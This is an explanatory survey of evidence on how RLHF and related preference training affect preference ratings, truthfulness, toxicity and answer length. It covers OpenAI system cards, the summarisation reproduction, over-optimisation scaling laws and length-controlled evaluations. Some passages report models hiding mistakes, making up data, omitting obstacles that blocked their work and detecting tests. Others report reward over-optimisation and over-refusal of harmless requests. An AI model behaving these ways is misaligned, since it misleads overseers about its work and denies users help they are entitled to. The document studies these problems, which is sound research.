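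People preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts, a lead of about 149 Elo points, but this gap, too, reflects every difference between the models.

Even a clean comparison would have tested more than human preferences, because OpenAI also added rewards from "rule-based reward models" during reinforcement learning. These were GPT-4 classifiers that graded a response against a written rubric, and they could reward the model for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. OpenAI compared the technique to DeepMind's work on Sparrow. The company had found that RLHF alone left models brittle, sometimes giving advice on committing crimes and sometimes refusing harmless requests, and it blamed this partly on vague instructions to the people who compared answers. An early GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the released version suggested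 duty-free shops and warned about smoking.

### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI now publishes far more safety results with each model, but the main comparisons are still between products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model, released in September, responded safely to difficult conversations resembling real ones, and compares the results with those of earlier releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did as well or better in every safety evaluation, except for a drop on hateful content in image tests that was not statistically significant. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI warned that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change.

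OpenAI built this benchmark around conversations that its existing models did not handle well, which gives any new model an advantage. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test of only the requests the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, in which attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. TruthfulQA has the same bias against GPT-3.

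Comparing Astra with its own base model would no longer answer the question either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, so a comparison with the base model would miss the alignment work done before post-training. A narrower test is still possible, as in OpenAI's 2024 study of how ChatGPT treats users with different names, which compared models immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

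Factuality results also depend on which earlier product OpenAI chooses as the baseline. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The online magazine Aigazine gives these error rates from the card for the "Thinking" versions of three models.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
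| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more of them than GPT-5 did. An AI model with web access did the grading. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to the *Public evidence library*, a website that catalogues such reports. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If those errors came from earlier models, that test also favoured the newer one.

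OpenAI's recent honesty tests focus more on how a model describes its own work than on popular misconceptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on what models do when a search tool is broken, on "blocker deception" and on errors flagged by users. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

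Newer models have not improved steadily on this kind of honesty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

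The new Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot confirm that, but a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Comparing the model with a base model or an earlier product would not reveal this difference.

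## Learning to summarise: a public reproduction and tests of model size

Summarisation offers a cleaner test of RLHF than comparisons between released products, because outsiders could train on the human preference data that OpenAI published from its 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. Those who did found, as OpenAI had, that RLHF improved the summaries and that larger models wrote better ones. Other experiments suggest that a larger model gains less from RLHF if its reward model stays the same size. This evidence bears only on the preference claim, because none of the main studies tested models on TruthfulQA or measured toxicity.

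### OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and about two-thirds of these posts were about relationships. They trained SFT models on the writers' summaries, then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of the same post for the RLHF stage.

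Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from an SFT model ten times larger only 43% of the time. On a single Elo scale, the smaller model would lead the larger by about 127 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries beat the posters' about 70% of the time.

Because the baseline is SFT, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF than most of the later product reports. But the SFT models learned only from summaries written by Reddit users, while the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of paid human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair comparison would have spent as much labour on writing new, high-quality summaries for SFT, which they could not afford. Some of the gain may therefore come from better data rather than reinforcement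 learning.

Some of the RLHF models' advantage also came from writing longer summaries. When the researchers adjusted statistically for length, the larger model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

The judges also rated the RLHF models' summaries as more accurate than the SFT models'. InstructGPT, by contrast, later invented content more often than its SFT baseline. The judges' accuracy ratings measured only whether a summary matched the post. A faithful summary of a false post would score as fully accurate, so the ratings are weak evidence about truthfulness in TruthfulQA's sense.

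The researchers tested how far they could optimise by training several models against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, quality fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until higher reward scores went with worse summaries. One heavily optimised model reached a KL divergence of 250, while the two final models, trained with a stronger penalty, reached 18 and 14.

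### A reproduction with public models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's posts and comparisons. They chose it over InstructGPT partly because short summaries are quicker to generate and easier to judge than general answers. They wrote the training code from scratch and released it with their models and training logs.

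They used three base models from Pythia, a public model family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for good settings at separate stages. The most important change was that GPT-3.5, rather than people, compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own.

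The main trends with model size replicated. Larger SFT models wrote summaries that overlapped more with the originals, larger reward models predicted human choices better, and larger RLHF models won more of their comparisons. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80%. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

| Reward model size | Agreement with human choices (%) | Agreement with GPT-3.5 (%) |
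|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8 | about 40 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9 | 76.7 |

The reproduction's results agree fairly closely with OpenAI's where the two can be compared. OpenAI found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points. In the reproduction, accuracy rose 6.1 points between the smallest and largest models, or about 2.2 points per doubling.

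The win rates are harder to compare because GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of people. It chose longer summaries more often, though the RLHF models beat the SFT models at every length. The table also shows that the smallest models' reward model predicted people's choices better than chance but matched GPT-3.5's choices less than half the time. Training may therefore have pushed these models towards summaries that people would choose but GPT-3.5 would not, which would exaggerate the trend with model size.

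Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs also failed outright. Their KL divergence rose to around 50 and 85, and they got more total reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Someone who trained only one model at this size could have concluded that RLHF worked or that it failed, depending on the seed.

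### Details that change the outcome

Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 details that a typical paper leaves out or mentions only in passing. Several can change the result even when the data and the stated method are the same.

The reproduction padded short texts with a separate token so that the model would learn when to stop writing. Training processes texts in batches of equal length, so short texts need padding, and many programmers use the end-of-text marker for this. Because training ignores padding, the model then never learns to produce the marker and often keeps writing. The longer outputs can affect judges' preferences.

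The marker matters again during PPO, because the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end of a finished summary. In one example, it gave 0.65 at the marker and meaningless scores as low as −7.04 at earlier positions. A summary that hits the length limit before it ends has no valid score, so the researchers gave it a fixed score of −1, as they believed OpenAI had done. This also taught the models to finish within the limit.

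Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because it distorts both PPO's updates and the KL penalty. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update. Suppose a model writes a token with a probability of 30%, and the program then recomputes that probability as 33% because different parts are switched off. The ratio is 1.1, even though training has not yet changed the model.

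PPO also needs a value network, which predicts the reward a half-finished answer will receive once complete. Stiennon and colleagues had found that training reached clearly higher rewards when this network was separate from the language model, because early updates to a shared network could damage the language model's existing abilities. The separate network could also start as a copy of the reward model. The reproduction did the same, which required more memory.

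Reward whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Its effect is the easiest to measure because the researchers trained models with and without it. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often, but the difference in win rate largely disappeared among summaries of similar length. This technical setting therefore changed the headline preference result mostly by changing how much the models wrote.

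### The shape of over-optimisation

OpenAI returned to over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring it precisely takes far more human judgements than a laboratory can easily buy, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model in place of human judges. They used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

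They wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold score *R*, one for choosing the best of *n* answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{best\text{-}of\text{-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant *α* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both take different values in the two formulas. Anthropic had found that the score of the reward model used in training rises roughly in proportion to *d*. The gold score bends downwards because of the *β* term.

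The second formula peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is *β* times *d*. The table uses an illustrative *α* of 0.5 and shows the gold score for a weaker reward model with a *β* of 0.2 and a stronger one with a *β* of 0.15.

| KL divergence | Gold score, *β* = 0.2 | Gold score, *β* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
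| 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

With the weaker reward model, performance peaks at a divergence of about 20, and by 148 the language model is no better than when it started. With the stronger one, the peak comes at about 106 and is over 70% higher. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before results worsen. In the reinforcement learning experiments, *β* fell steadily as reward models grew, while *α* hardly changed. Anthropic had also found larger reward models harder to exploit.

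The curves also show why one divergence limit cannot suit every method. Picking the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of only 3.2, whereas OpenAI's final PPO summarisers reached 14 and 18. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve the answers and to make them worse, but it reached a higher peak when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores.

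Varying the KL penalty made little difference to the best gold score a model could reach at a given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that its own very weak penalty was unnecessary, though Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the other settings.

The formulas have since fitted results from some other methods. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also describes GPT-4-judged win rates for a method with no separate reward model, once a different measure of optimisation replaces the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and two similar methods still over-optimise without a separate reward model, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

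How much preference data a laboratory needs is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved after that, but they found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

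Here *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model. The formula comes from treating the problem as a search for the best item in a large random collection, where each further improvement takes many more comparisons to find. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more real benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

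The researchers tested the effect of the number of comparisons, *M*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula, which uses the square root of log *M*, fitted the results well, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. That square root grows by only about 40% when *M* increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a formula using plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The researchers selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train language models or use human judges.

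### Whether larger models gain less

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, training both against the same reward model. The larger one started with better answers and improved less. Both peaked at almost the same divergence and showed nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger model did not over-optimise more. They got similar results with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two language model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

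In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found the same decline in much larger models. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained language models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. The researchers suggested that errors in the reward model limited the gains of the larger models. The larger models may also have had less room to improve.

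These gains were on tests of mathematics, programming and science, which have right answers. The reward model had learned from correctness labels as well as human preferences. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a fixed reward model helps larger models less, but it does not directly measure how much the training increases people's preference for the models' answers.

Hou and colleagues also compared reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters while keeping the language model at 9 billion. In one set of PPO runs, average accuracy on five tests rose from 50.7% after SFT to 52.3% with the smaller reward model and 53.5% with the larger one. But the smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test they used to measure general preference. They thought the larger one might have fitted the noise in its training data.

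That explanation would limit what the gold-model experiments can show. Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold-model score as the better one, so the proxies learned from perfectly consistent labels. Human judges are less consistent, and OpenAI's summarisation judges agreed with one another only 72% of the time on the training data. A large reward model may have less of an advantage when its training labels are that noisy.

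The decline is compatible with the better results for larger models in OpenAI's summarisation work and its reproduction, where the reward model was always the same size as the language model. Anthropic also enlarged both models together and saw similar gains at every size. InstructGPT's reward model stayed the same size throughout, which may have held back the largest model. Whether larger models gain less may therefore depend on whether the reward model grows with them.

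Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that larger reward models help, at least when another model evaluates the results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that, over repeated rounds of training, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to better scores from a gold-standard model than ones with 70 million. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran the broadest recent test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers to compare. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

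Some of the judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. With verdict-only judges, quality improved as either the judge or the language model grew, and a 4-billion-parameter language model did best with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. The scores measure final quality, so they don't conflict with the finding that larger models improve less from their starting points.

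The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The results also complicate the earlier finding that over-optimisation hardly depends on the language model's size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest writers were still near their best after about 460 training steps, when training ended. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at around step 130. The larger models may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

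*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites contrary evidence from earlier work on methods like DPO, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls over-optimisation "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. That is fair as a description of how widely it occurs, but how its severity changes with size seems to depend on the training method and the judge.

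Using a gold model instead of people makes these experiments affordable, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores. Raychev and colleagues found that in one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's highest-rated writer began with the same line. They also had a second, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories by writers trained with the two kinds of judge. The larger model preferred the story from the verdict-only judges' writers in only 42 pairs, although the gold model had rated those writers much higher.

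## Open assistants, and how much of the preference gain is length and style

Groups outside the large companies have replicated the preference gains with public models and data, and truthfulness usually improved too. But SFT alone reduced toxicity as much as RLHF did, and part of the preference gain came from longer answers. In the most detailed recent results, a large preference gain remains after correcting for length, though safety scores are lower than those of the SFT models.

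### PPO on a public model

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University and the Chinese company ByteDance, used a method close to the original three-stage recipe. They worked mainly with LLaMA, a public Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and with a version of it given extra training in Chinese. They trained the English reward model on 160,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had released, and hired annotators to label 39,000 comparisons in Chinese.

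On English prompts meant to test harmlessness, human raters preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the RLHF model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. If the remaining comparisons were ties, excluding them gives RLHF a lead of about 437 Elo points on harmlessness but only 67 on helpfulness. Raters also preferred the Chinese RLHF model on both kinds of prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF cut the English model's losses to ChatGPT on harmlessness prompts from 45% to 24%, and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%.

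Ordinary PPO had failed at first. The reward rose and the training loss settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better, because the model had fallen into a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Better warning signs were longer answers, a rising KL divergence from the SFT model, and unusually certain next-word predictions.

The version that worked, PPO-max, rescaled each reward using the average and spread of earlier rewards and cut off extreme values. It applied a KL penalty to every token and trained the value network before updating the language model. Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical for long training runs, whereas Anthropic had suspected that its own much weaker penalty was unnecessary. PPO also failed when Zheng and colleagues started from the base model without SFT.

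Even the stable version lowered the Chinese model's scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Mixing ordinary text into the training made the drop smaller, as it had at OpenAI. A drop in a model of this size also fits Anthropic's finding that RLHF reduces accuracy in models below roughly 10 billion parameters.

### Supervised fine-tuning alone

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) provides a control for these results. Researchers at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on public collections of example answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. The table compares the base models with models trained on either a mixture of human-written examples or ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had posted online, with many answers from OpenAI's models.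 ToxiGen scores are the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic, and TruthfulQA scores are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Parameters | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, human-written | ToxiGen, ShareGPT | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, human-written | TruthfulQA, ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.4 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |
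| 13 billion | 82.6 | 76.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 60.0 |
| 30 billion | 85.7 | 34.5 | 0.1 | 28.3 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| 65 billion | 85.4 | 25.3 | 0.6 | 31.2 | 40.4 | 63.5 |

Training models to imitate chatbot answers almost eliminated toxicity in the larger ones. It also raised TruthfulQA scores by 22 to 34 points, whereas all of Meta's post-training of Llama 2-Chat raised them by 14 to 24. Gains of this size therefore do not require RLHF.

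The control still reflects some RLHF, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences and a model that imitates ChatGPT's answers inherits some of that training. The human-written mixture did much less for either measure. Human-written data can still help a lot if it suits the purpose. Training the 13-billion-parameter model only on Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, cut its toxicity to 5.2% and raised its TruthfulQA score to 48.6%.

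Some of the fall in toxicity may come from models refusing more often. On the same prompts, which were designed to draw out hateful text, ChatGPT's output was toxic 27.7% of the time and GPT-4's 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own models had learned to refuse too readily, rejecting anything mildly toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusing with being helpful.

They also concluded that TruthfulQA scores do not improve with model size after this training. That is slightly too strong, since the largest model in the table beats the smallest for both training sets, though scores rise unevenly. Larger models gave more true answers but also hedged more. The 30-billion-parameter ShareGPT model's answers were truthful 81% of the time and informative 71% of the time, compared with 69% and 91% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

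### Which preference data help

The same institute later added preference training to a fixed SFT model, varying one ingredient at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. In the selected results below, truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score, and safety combines ToxiGen with a test of whether the model refuses the right requests. Instruction following combines GPT-4's preferences with a test of checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count.

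| Training data | Comparisons | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors, 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors, 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| HelpSteer (hired annotators) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
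| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

Truthfulness rose with 12 of the 14 datasets and instruction following with 13. According to the paper's abstract, good data improves results by up to 8%, but the best dataset added 8.6 points to instruction following and 12.7 to truthfulness. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, stayed within about a point of the SFT model's, so the training changed the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

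Leaked test questions probably do not explain the truthfulness gain. The researchers used a release of UltraFeedback that leaves out TruthfulQA's questions. A model trained only on 811 comparisons built from those questions scored 55.7, slightly below the SFT model.

The best data, UltraFeedback, used judgements from GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models on several qualities, and the average score decided which answer won. Whether strong or weak models had written the answers made little difference, so GPT-4's judgements seem to have mattered more than the answers themselves. This supports preference training as a method but is weaker evidence about *human* preferences.

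Training on Anthropic's human comparisons raised truthfulness by nine points but instruction following by only about one. Training on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, improved instruction following more than truthfulness and cut safety by 25 to 34 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Whether preference training makes a model safer therefore depends heavily on whose preferences it uses.

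PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average across five datasets of matched size, mostly through better reasoning, coding and safety. But its truthfulness scores averaged 2.5 points lower than DPO's. With Anthropic's data, reduced to 60,908 comparisons, DPO raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 60.0, and PPO only to 58.0. With the Stack Exchange and 2023 Chatbot Arena data, PPO made the model slightly less truthful than it was after SFT. PPO, the algorithm in the original claim, is less reliable than DPO on truthfulness, at least at this size.

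Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all tests only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger reward model was clearly better at choosing among 16 ready-made answers, improving on the SFT model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Most of that advantage disappeared when the reward models were used for PPO training. The experiments scored by a gold-standard model had suggested a bigger benefit.

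The main pattern recurred on another base model. With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, the truthfulness score was 59.2 after SFT, 71.4 after DPO and 72.8 after PPO with the larger reward model. Absolute scores are not comparable between laboratories. On the same benchmark, Ivison and colleagues reported 88.0 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, whereas Meta had reported 62.18. This gap is larger than almost any gain from RLHF that either laboratory reports, and may be due to each using its own automatic graders.

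### Answer length

These studies relied heavily on automatic judges, which favour long answers. Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Across their 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens per answer. They also built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more distinct tokens, and its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates.

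GPT-4 also gave a higher win rate to a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on chatbot answers (48.6%) than to a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written ones (43.4%). But human experts, judging each answer on its own, found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

Reward models can have the same bias. In the Chinese cases where Zheng and colleagues' reward model differed most from human preferences, the response it scored higher was notably longer and often contained made-up information. For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, it scored a long biography with the wrong birth date and birthplace above a short, correct one.

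Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and conversations in which a model had written deliberately better and worse replies (RLCD). They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models only within each group:

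$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}^{PPO}_b - \bar{R}^{SFT}_b\right)$$

Here *b* is a length group, *n_b* is the number of answers in it, *N* is the total number of answers, and the two *R̄_b* terms are the average rewards of the PPO and SFT answers in the group. The result is the non-length reward gain (NRG), which would be zero if PPO had only made answers longer without raising the average reward at any given length.

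They also ran PPO with no learned reward model at all. The reward depended only on the number of tokens in the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on the answer's length. With the target length *L* set to 156 tokens, as it was for WebGPT, a 100-token answer earns 0.64, a 156-token answer earns 1, and a 230-token answer earns 0.53.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
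|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only PPO (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

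The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Length also accounted for most of the ordinary reward gain on two of the three datasets. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That estimate is unreliable because few SFT and PPO answers were of similar length, but the share was still only 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

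The judges may have been responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers were 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's and won 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer answers, but these won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run also made the answers longer, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty stops the model from padding its answers in easy ways, such as repetition, and so pushes it to write more descriptively. If so, rewarding length also improved the content.

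The win rates come from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, which may prefer longer answers. People also tend to prefer longer answers, though the available evidence suggests their preference is weaker. In OpenAI's summarisation work, length explained about a third of the larger model's lead with human judges.

Length bias starts in the preference data, and the reward model amplifies it. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack Exchange and 63% on RLCD. The reward models matched it 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time, so they had learned more than length. But their most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

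Balancing the data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer had mixed results. On Stack Exchange, the resulting answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. This shows that preference training can improve answers while shortening them. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

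### What remains after correction

Later evaluations try to remove the effect of length statistically. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval in 2024 by modelling GPT-4's choices with a separate term for the difference in length. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta$$

where *p* is the chance that the model wins, Δ is a measure of how much longer its answer is than the reference model's, *a* is its advantage at equal length and *b* is the judge's taste for length. The corrected win rate is the value of *p* when Δ is zero. Suppose a model wins 70% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.85, and the length term accounts for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.45 corresponds to a corrected win rate of 61%.

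*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the corrected measure after each stage of training for models that the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The preference stage used DPO on synthetic comparisons. The final stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which involves no preference judgements because it rewards the model only for answers that a program can confirm, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. TruthfulQA here is the multiple-choice version based on the probability the model gives to true answers, and safety is an average of six tests.

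| Parameters | Measure | SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Length-controlled win rate | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | Length-controlled win rate | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 70 billion | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| 70 billion | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | Length-controlled win rate | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
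| 405 billion | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

With length held equal, DPO still produced a large preference gain over SFT, adding 19 to 23 points to the corrected win rate at every size. The gain in Elo shrinks as models grow, from about 220 points at 8 billion parameters to 176 at 70 billion and 142 at 405 billion. Larger models also improved less in experiments with a fixed reward model, although the comparison is inexact because the preference data differed somewhat between the Tülu sizes.

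Lambert and colleagues measured truthfulness gains of 9 and 12 points. Long or hedged answers cannot explain these gains, just as they cannot explain Anthropic's multiple-choice results.

Safety fell after DPO at all three sizes. The SFT models had little room to improve after training on a pool with about 111,000 prompts that concerned safety or made requests the model should decline. A shortage of such prompts in the preference stage probably didn't cause the drop, since they made up about 15% of the preference pool, compared with 12% of the SFT pool. In these models, as in InstructGPT, most of the safety gain from post-training came from SFT.

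The main objection to length control is that long answers are sometimes better. A fuller explanation of a bug or a medical risk takes more words, and Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative. When the extra length adds useful content, the correction removes part of a real improvement. It can also correct too little, because it doesn't adjust for other features that make the judge prefer an answer, such as a confident tone or neat formatting.

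Bias is harder to correct when the judge's preferences match those in the training data. Ivison and colleagues trained on GPT-4's preferences and measured success partly with GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate kept rising over three passes through the prompts, but accuracy on GSM8k peaked after one pass and performance on the checkable instructions peaked after half a pass. Selecting by win rate alone would have favored the longest-trained model, even though it had become worse at mathematics and at following instructions exactly.

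Developers can also limit length during training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) selected preference data for their Instruct models to encourage concise answers, and report that the models stayed brief through later reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute released the data and intermediate models from every stage at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so outsiders can measure what each stage contributed. The headline results for its flagship model, which writes out its reasoning, mostly cover mathematics, reasoning and programming. They include a length-controlled win rate but neither TruthfulQA nor a toxicity test.

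### Public leaderboards

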